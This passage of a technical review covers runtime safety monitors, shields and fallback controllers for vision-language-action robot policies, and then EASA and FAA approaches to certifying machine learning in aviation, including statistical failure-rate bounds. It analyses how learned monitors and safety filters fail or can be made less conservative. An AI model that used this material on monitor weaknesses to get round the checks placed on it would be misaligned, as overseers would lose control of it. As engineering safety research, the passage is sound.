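where D is the robot's highest concentration on any inputs, compared with visiting all inputs evenly. The SmolVLA version has 27 inputs, 11 from the lidar and 16 from the context vector. If the robot used only half the range of each one, D would be at least 2²⁷, or about 134 million, and the bound would be far above 100%. The absence of violations in the tests is better evidence of safety here than the theorem is.

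In these tests, a shield could more simply check every action against every rule, without using the map. This would take almost no computation, because the indoor robot has only three actions and five rules. Corsi and colleagues' case for verification is stronger where actions are continuous and finding a safe replacement action is slow. The map also gives engineers an idea, before deployment, of where the shield might have to intervene.

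The team then moved a version of the indoor policy to a real robot without retraining it. In 18 episodes with the shield, the robot reached the goal 11 times and never collided. Without the shield, it also reached the goal 11 times but collided in five episodes. This is encouraging, although 18 episodes without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 15%.

The guarantee could fail if the lidar software misses an obstacle or overstates its distance, because the robot could then hit something even though the safety module followed every rule. If a ray returns no reading, the software records the maximum distance of 3 metres, so a pane of glass that reflected nothing back would look like open space. The software also averages the last three to five scans, taken about ten times a second. An average of five scans is 0.2 seconds old, which hardly matters for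 this slow robot but would overstate the gap by 0.4 metres for one approaching an obstacle at 2 m/s. The 11 rays are 18 degrees apart, so a thin table leg 20 centimetres away can stand undetected between two of them.

### The wrong medicine, gently delivered

These monitors measure only distances and speeds, so, like the verified motor software, they would let the VLA deliver potassium chloride instead of saline as long as it moved gently. Corsi and colleagues state this limit, giving the example of a rule that a robot should not put a glass near the edge of a table, which requires recognising the glass.

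Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single safety layer could cover everything. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. The first layer compares the plan with the request and the care home's policies before the robot has observed anything. The second checks whether current conditions allow the plan, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third limits force and distance while the robot moves. Each later layer needs information that the earlier ones do not yet have.

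The case for exactly three layers depends on how one divides up the information, but the general point is convincing. If the layers work with probabilities of 95%, 99% and 99.99%, the chance that all three work is between about 94% and 95%, and improving the collision monitor further would barely raise it. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to estimate these probabilities for language-model agents, whose successive steps are not independent.

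For this case, the hospital could add a barcode scanner beside the hand-over tray and software that keeps the gripper closed unless the code on the bag matches the order. Otherwise, the robot would hold the bag and call a nurse. Engineers could verify that software, and the guarantee would again hold whatever the VLA did, as long as the label and the order were correct. This works because every bag already has a barcode that identifies it. A request such as "tidy the shelf so that nothing falls" has no equivalent code to scan, so the check would itself need a learned model.

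### Safe actions that lead nowhere

A filter that always picks the safe command closest to the network's can keep a robot safe but prevent it from completing its task. If a trolley blocks the aisle and the VLA keeps commanding "forward", the closest safe command in every cycle is to stand still. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes this problem and keeps the barrier condition as a strict requirement, but adds a preference for commands that follow a route around the obstacle.

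Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, tested safety filters on simulated household tasks and added up the safety penalties in each episode. A filter that judged only the next move made the policy much safer, but the policy then often failed to finish the task. Their method, VICS-G, intervenes only after signs of trouble, such as a repeat of a move that has just failed, and favours actions that seem to leave a way to complete the task.

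| Task | Method | Success | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | Unmodified policy | 78.0% | 7.97 |
| | Next move only | 67.5% | 0.93 |
| | VICS-G | 75.5% | 3.39 |
| Fetch an object | Unmodified policy | 48.8% | 15.05 |
| | Next move only | 30.8% | 2.97 |
| | VICS-G | 51.2% | 10.78 |

The lowest costs are partly misleading because episodes also ended sooner under the strict filter, and a robot that has given up on its task causes no further collisions. VICS-G cannot replace a barrier, since it uses a rule of thumb to estimate what remains possible, and more than two-thirds of the safety cost of fetching remained.

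Interventions can also make the VLA's later commands worse. When a filter pushes an arm off its usual path, the cameras show a scene unlike the training recordings, and the next command may suffer. Huang and colleagues therefore kept the number of demonstrations the same but included some in which a person completed the task along curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right. On a real arm with a safety filter, up to 90% of attempts were then both safe and successful, in a setting where policies trained on the usual demonstrations scored 0%. They prove that extra demonstrations bring the training data closer to what the robot will meet if the new paths resemble the filtered ones more than the old paths did. Nobody can check that condition in advance, because the filtered paths depend on the room, the filter and the policy.

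*Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) records the corrections a barrier filter would have made, trains a policy on them, and then runs the policy without the filter. This may produce a better policy, but removing the filter also removes the guarantee it provided.

### Detecting danger and choosing what to do

Some runtime monitors for VLAs are themselves neural networks. In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one to score each chunk of actions before the robot executes it. On test data, the monitor passed 2% of the bad chunks and rejected 4.9% of the good ones. When it rejects a chunk, the VLA proposes another, up to five in total. This raised the average success rate on LIBERO from 30.8% to 37.6%.

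But if the monitor rejects all five, the robot executes whichever scores best. This keeps the robot moving but leaves it without a verified fallback, so the system cannot offer a Simplex guarantee. Each check also takes about 184 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s would travel 37 centimetres. *Pre-VLA* is better understood as a way to improve a policy's performance.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested whether learned monitors can pick good alternatives. It started with an ideal monitor that had an exact copy of the simulator. Before each decision, this monitor simulated the VLA's next half-second of movement and checked for violations, such as pushing the wrong object or tilting a carried one too far. If it found any, it tried 15 other chunks of movement from the VLA. If all were unsafe, it also tried two fixed motions, lifting the gripper straight up or up and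 away from the nearest object. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the monitor raised the share of violation-free π0.5 episodes from 70.5% to 94% but lowered task success from 88% to 83%.

The learned monitors had mostly learned which situations are dangerous, not which actions are safe in a given situation. They recognised danger fairly well, and the best of them rated a randomly chosen dangerous action as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one 86% of the time. But a monitor given only the scene, and not the proposed action, did equally well. When the learned monitors had to compare actions available in the same scene, they ranked a safe one above an unsafe one only 55–56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They would therefore be little help in choosing a safe action for a robot already in danger. More training might help, since only 1,641 of the 46,202 decisions in the training data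 offered both safe and unsafe actions.

Choosing well also requires very accurate measurements. The ideal monitor lost 70% of its safety gain on one group of tasks and 34% on another when Bolla gave it object positions with a typical error of 3.2 millimetres.

These results favour the older design. In over 40% of the cases where the VLA's plan was unsafe, all 64 of its alternatives were unsafe too, so no method of choosing among them could have worked. Trying the two fixed motions whenever the plan looked unsafe, without ranking any alternatives, came within 4 percentage points of the full method's safety. However, even this simpler version needed the exact simulator to test the motions. The full method also took 5 to 8 seconds whenever it found a problem, while the robot makes a new decision every quarter of a second.

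### Intervening too often

A monitor can meet every safety requirement by never letting the robot move, but then the robot can't do its task. Bensalem and colleagues concede that their architecture doesn't solve this problem, because it certifies only safety and not task completion.

In the store room, a robot that must stay 1.6 metres from anyone who might walk towards it would spend much of the day braking. Slowing down works better than stopping, because at 0.5 m/s the robot needs only 8 centimetres to stop. An approaching person covers 34 centimetres in that time, so a gap of 42 centimetres is enough. A monitor that lowers the speed limit as people come closer could let the robot keep working in a busy aisle, with a proof as simple as the original one.

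Several research groups are trying to make Simplex less conservative. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex controller to avoid unnecessary takeovers. The paper extends this cooperation to the software that interprets sensor data. Jäger and colleagues use two fallback controllers instead of one. Their system accepts a command if either fallback could recover from it, so the complex controller keeps control slightly longer.

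That extra freedom reduces the safety margin. With a half-second horizon, Jäger's physical robot stayed within its limit in all 86 takeovers when it had one fallback, but broke the limit in three of 43 when it had two. A cautious monitor partly makes up for errors in the model, and this protection disappears as engineers make the monitor more precise.

### Machines that cannot stop

Braking is a good fallback for the hospital's robot because a stationary robot is nearly always safe. But even a ground robot may have no safe option, as the rules in FEARL's indoor test show. An obstacle close on the left rules out both turning left and going forward, and one close on the right rules out both turning right and going forward. In a narrow gap, the rules therefore forbid all three of the robot's actions, which do not include stopping.

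An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback might be to climb. Part of the calculation is the same as for braking. If the aircraft is descending at 20 m/s, takes one second to respond and then accelerates upwards at 5 m/s², it loses 20 metres during the delay and another 40 before it stops descending. The monitor must therefore act at least 60 metres above any obstacle.

But the aircraft is still flying at that point, so the fallback has to keep it safe until it lands. Zheng and colleagues suggest hovering as a fallback for drones, which is safe only while the battery lasts. A state would therefore count as recoverable only if the battery had enough charge for the drone to hover, reach a landing place and descend. *Towards Safe World Models* likewise treats stopping safely as a separate goal that requires more than suppressing the current command.

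If the drone also has to find a clear place to land, the fallback must tell an empty field from a crowded one. That normally takes a camera and a trained network, so the fallback would depend on the same kind of component it was supposed to replace. Runtime assurance works best where a simple controller can reach safety using measurements that engineers already trust, as may be the case for an aircraft with a conventional autopilot and a known runway within range. A delivery drone over an unfamiliar town may have no such controller.

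## How aviation regulators treat machine learning

A drone that needs a neural network to find a clear place to land may have no simpler controller to fall back on. A regulator could then approve the drone only by accepting evidence about the network itself. That evidence cannot include the usual trace from code to requirements, because training does not produce one.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a detailed proposal for what could replace the trace from requirements to code. Broadly, the agency wants developers to state the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the data covers those conditions, and measure how well the network performs on data not used to train it.

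### From tracing code to checking data

EASA defines learning assurance as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting network must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with new inputs and be robust. This definition comes from the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is not binding, but EASA already applies it to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for features that the ordinary rules do not cover.

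The work starts with an operational design domain (ODD), a description of the conditions the network must handle. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the ODD might specify daylight, paved runways, visibility of at least 5 kilometres, a distance of 0.5 to 5 kilometres and an approach angle of 2 to 4 degrees. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the newest issue of the concept paper, EASA treats such descriptions as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can check whether an input lay within the declared conditions even when they can't trace a particular weight to the requirement it serves.

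The ODD also determines what data the developers need. If they describe the conditions with five quantities and divide each into four ranges, there are 1,024 combinations, so 100 images of each would total about 100,000. With ten quantities there are more than a million combinations, and some will probably have no images. The list of quantities can also omit something important, such as reflections on a wet runway. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method for defining ODDs because EASA gives developers no further guidance.

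Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests going up the right. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W:

1. Engineers write the requirements for the network and define its ODD.
2. They collect and label data, check its quality, and divide it into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They train the network on the ground. It does not learn anything further in flight.
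4. They measure its performance on the test data, which completes the first V.
5. They turn the trained network into software for the aircraft's computer, following the ordinary software rules.
6. They check that this software still behaves like the network they trained, and then test the whole system.

The sixth step is necessary because changing the hardware or number format can change a network's outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to make this check once the network is part of the larger system, rather than on a single piece of software.

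Developers also have to record the data and training run that produced each version of the network. This is a kind of traceability, but it covers how the network was made rather than what it is meant to do. If the runway detector failed in snow, the records could show that no training image contained snow, but not which weights were responsible.

In one of its objectives, EASA asks for a numerical bound on how much worse the network might do on new data. Testing alone can give a simple bound. If the network makes no errors on 3,000 independent test images, its error rate on similar images is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But a camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 0.1% would mean 36 errors an hour. The rest of the system would have to tolerate these errors, for example by comparing successive images.

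### Explanations for pilots and engineers

EASA also makes explainability an objective. It defines this as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and at a suitable time. The definition depends on who is asking:

- **Pilots and air traffic controllers** need operational explainability, which helps them to anticipate the system and decide whether to follow it. A runway detector might report that glare is hiding the left edge of the runway.
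- **Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators** need development explainability. They want to find causal links between inputs and outputs, discover where the network performs poorly, and detect bias in the data.

Neither kind requires reverse engineering the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the output, as an acceptable technique. A pilot with ten seconds to decide could not use a complete circuit diagram of the network, so the diagram would not meet the operational objective. EASA wants developers to open the black box "as much as practicable" and expects extra safety measures for the remaining risk.

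This standard is realistic, given how little of a large network anyone can explain. But the definition's requirement that explanations be "reliable" is demanding. A heatmap can look sensible and still misrepresent what the network computed, and a pilot has no way to notice. A safety-related explanation would need to be tested for faithfulness, and explanation methods have often done poorly on such tests.

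### ForMuLA and the ageing bearing

Some of EASA's objectives are suitable for formal proof. EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace studied which ones in a project called ForMuLA, and reported the results in April 2023. According to EASA's summary, formal methods can help assess whether a model is stable, is robust, and complies with its intended behaviour.

The project's example was a deep-learning model that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. The team used formal methods and supporting statistics to examine the data's quality and the model's stability, robustness and behaviour.

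Bearings are a good subject because engineers can write some facts about wear as formulas. For example, they might require that the estimate never rises when vibration increases and all other readings stay the same. A verifier could check this by giving the two sets of readings to two copies of the network and comparing the outputs. Engineers have no formula that simple for "this is a runway". A proof also cannot show that the bearings in the data resemble those in service, so representative data, the central objective of learning assurance, still needs other evidence.

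EASA concludes in its summary that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs. Despite progress since 2023, they still need more work to handle any model the size of a robot policy.

### The European proposals

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1 the system assists and a person makes every decision. At Level 2 it can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3 it has full authority, and a person either monitors it from a distance or is not involved. The hospital's robot, which acts without anyone approving each movement, would be Level 3 if these rules applied to hospitals.

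These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on how much harm a failure could cause. Under the 2024 concept paper, which covers only Levels 1 and 2, EASA will initially accept no learned components for aircraft at assurance levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled data, the highest level it will accept is D.

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules on 10 November 2025, partly to bring the requirements of the EU's AI Act into aviation. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2, and applies to supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrid systems and generative AI will come later. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses as of September, according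 to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is supposed to apply the general framework to particular areas such as aircraft and aerodromes. EASA plans to continue this phase of its work until 2027, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from an explicit store of knowledge) and Level 3 automation. EASA accepted comments until 12 August.

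Two ideas in the essay by mefby would matter for large networks. The first is "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the person watching a Level 3 system. This independent system resembles the monitor in runtime assurance and would presumably need equally trustworthy sensors. The second idea would lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that clearly makes flying safer overall, except where a failure could be catastrophic. The 2024 paper allows no such reductions for learned components.

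### ED-324 and the American approach

Airlines and manufacturers operate across borders, so regulators usually rely on joint standards like DO-178C. The equivalent for machine learning is ED-324, which the American body SAE calls ARP6983. It was due to be published in June 2026 but was not. In early December, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026 and a working group meeting on 7 December. Disagreement may have contributed to the delay. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee, reports that the first SAE ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments.

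The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service. On aircraft, it will apply only up to assurance level C. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. For ground-based air traffic systems, the August 2025 draft would go one assurance level higher than EASA's 2024 concept paper accepts, so meeting the finished standard would not guarantee EASA's approval.

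The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has taken a different route, which Bezzecchi and colleagues call "applications-first". Companies propose particular systems, the FAA agrees with each company on what evidence to provide, and broader guidance follows. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours starting with low-risk uses. It also distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights are fixed, from "learning" systems, which change in operation, and restricts initial approvals to learned systems.

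An early example is a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed too much computation. Collins described the network's ODD, data, training and test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing that the network complies with the rules. The tool is at level D because the pilot can ignore it. It also avoids one of the main difficulties with learned systems, because the developers can presumably use the older algorithm to get the right answer for any input and compare the network's output with it.

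The FAA has reservations about ED-324 because the draft emphasises how developers build a network more than what the finished network does. The agency wants requirements and evidence for measurable properties, including the expected error, the confidence in each output, and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. For the altitude tool, an engineer might have to show that one extra passenger never changes the recommendation by thousands of feet.

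The FAA and EASA are trying to coordinate. In June 2026 they announced regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). More recent FAA news mostly concerns the agency's own use of AI, which is separate from approving AI aboard aircraft. Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, reports that the agency has used an AI platform to monitor a rocket launch and is considering AI for handling certification projects.

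### Where language models stand

| Framework | Status in early December 2026 | Position on large language models |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in 2024 | Outside its scope |
| EASA's first proposed rules | Not yet adopted | Left for a later extension |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed, comments closed | Included, with strict limits on criticality |
| ED-324, first issue | Draft | No specific provision; supervised learning only |
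| FAA policy | Case by case | No specific rules |

The entry for Issue 03 relies on mefby's account of its opening chapters. EASA classes language models as hybrid AI, which mixes learning with other methods, so a proposal covering ordinary neural networks can leave language models out.

A VLA would fit badly into any of these frameworks. Developers can check that their robot recordings cover an ODD, but the underlying language model (Gemma, for π0.7) learned from data that somebody else collected for another purpose. According to mefby, Issue 03 would allow such ready-made models only with careful evaluation of their performance. When developers know less about the training data, more of their evidence has to come from testing the finished network.

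### What a billionth per hour would take

Testing can give a failure rate, and aviation has well-known targets for those. A catastrophic failure of a system on a large airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Suppose failures happen independently at a constant rate λ. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need this chance to be at most 5%, so

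T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

For a rate of 10⁻⁹, this is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. One failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. The table shows how long a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need if each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year.

| Worst effect | Usual target per hour | Failure-free hours | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
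| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

The target of 10⁻⁹ applies to a catastrophic failure of a whole system, such as the loss of all pitch control, so not every piece of aircraft software has to be tested to that level. Engineers normally reach the target by combining parts. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. Engineers can measure a rate of 10⁻⁵ for each channel, so no one has to test the pair for billions of hours.

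Two copies of one program make the same mistake on the same input, so their failure probabilities cannot be multiplied like those of parts that wear out at different times. Software therefore gets an assurance level instead of a failure rate.

The same reasoning suggests a way to use statistical testing on networks. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and an independent monitor misses one such error in 100,000. Together they would let through 10⁻⁹ dangerous errors per hour. Demonstrating the network's error rate would take only 30,000 failure-free hours. Testing the monitor would take 300,000 network errors, all of them caught, but engineers may be able to prove that a simple monitor works. The difficult part is showing that the two fail independently, since fog might cause both to fail at once.

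### Certifying a network by its failure rate

Some researchers want to make measured failure rates the basis of approval. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority should first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. Developers would then use a statistical method called RoMA to show that their network meets the limit:

1. RoMA makes many small random changes to an input and runs the network on each version.
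2. It records the highest score that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and transforms them if they do not.
4. It uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would cross a chosen threshold.

The approach needs no access to the weights, works on networks too large for formal verification, and requires a regulator to state openly how much risk is acceptable. On the small ACAS Xu networks, where an exact calculation is possible, RoMA's results differed from the exact ones by less than 1%, and RoMA took under 16 minutes while the exact calculation took hours. The approach would also produce evidence about the finished network, which is what the FAA wants.

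The main weakness is that very rare failures do not appear in the samples, so the estimated failure probability depends on the assumed curve. With 1,000 samples, testers can check the curve out to about three standard deviations from the average, but a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations out. If the true standard deviation were 10% larger than the estimate, the real probability would be about 25 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a normal distribution, for example when language models read misspelt text.

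An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and bounds the error with Hoeffding's inequality, which does not assume a normal distribution. Estimating an average between 0 and 1 to within t, with 95% confidence, takes about 1.84/t² samples. That is about 18,400 samples for t = 0.01 and 1.84 × 10¹⁸ for t = 10⁻⁹.

More samples would not help if they came from the wrong conditions. Suppose the runway detector always fails on one kind of wet surface, which it encounters on one flight in 100,000. A random sample of 1,000 flights would have a 99% chance of including no such flight. At an airport with that surface, the detector might fail on every rainy evening, even if its average failure rate is low. Once its weights are fixed, a network is ordinary software that either gives the right output for an input or does not. Its failure rate therefore depends on the inputs it receives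 as much as on the network, and can change when an airline opens a new route. The method also does not cover deliberate attacks, which Levy and Perl exclude.

Developers also cannot simply carry over the failure-free hours to a retrained version of the network.

Statistical evidence is therefore most convincing for failures with limited effects, for which a fleet could collect enough flight hours in weeks. EASA's Issue 03, as mefby describes it, would let developers gather data in "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights without controlling anything. This safely provides realistic inputs but does not test the system in closed loop. The pilot's commands determine what the cameras see next, so the data never include the situations that the network's own mistakes would create.
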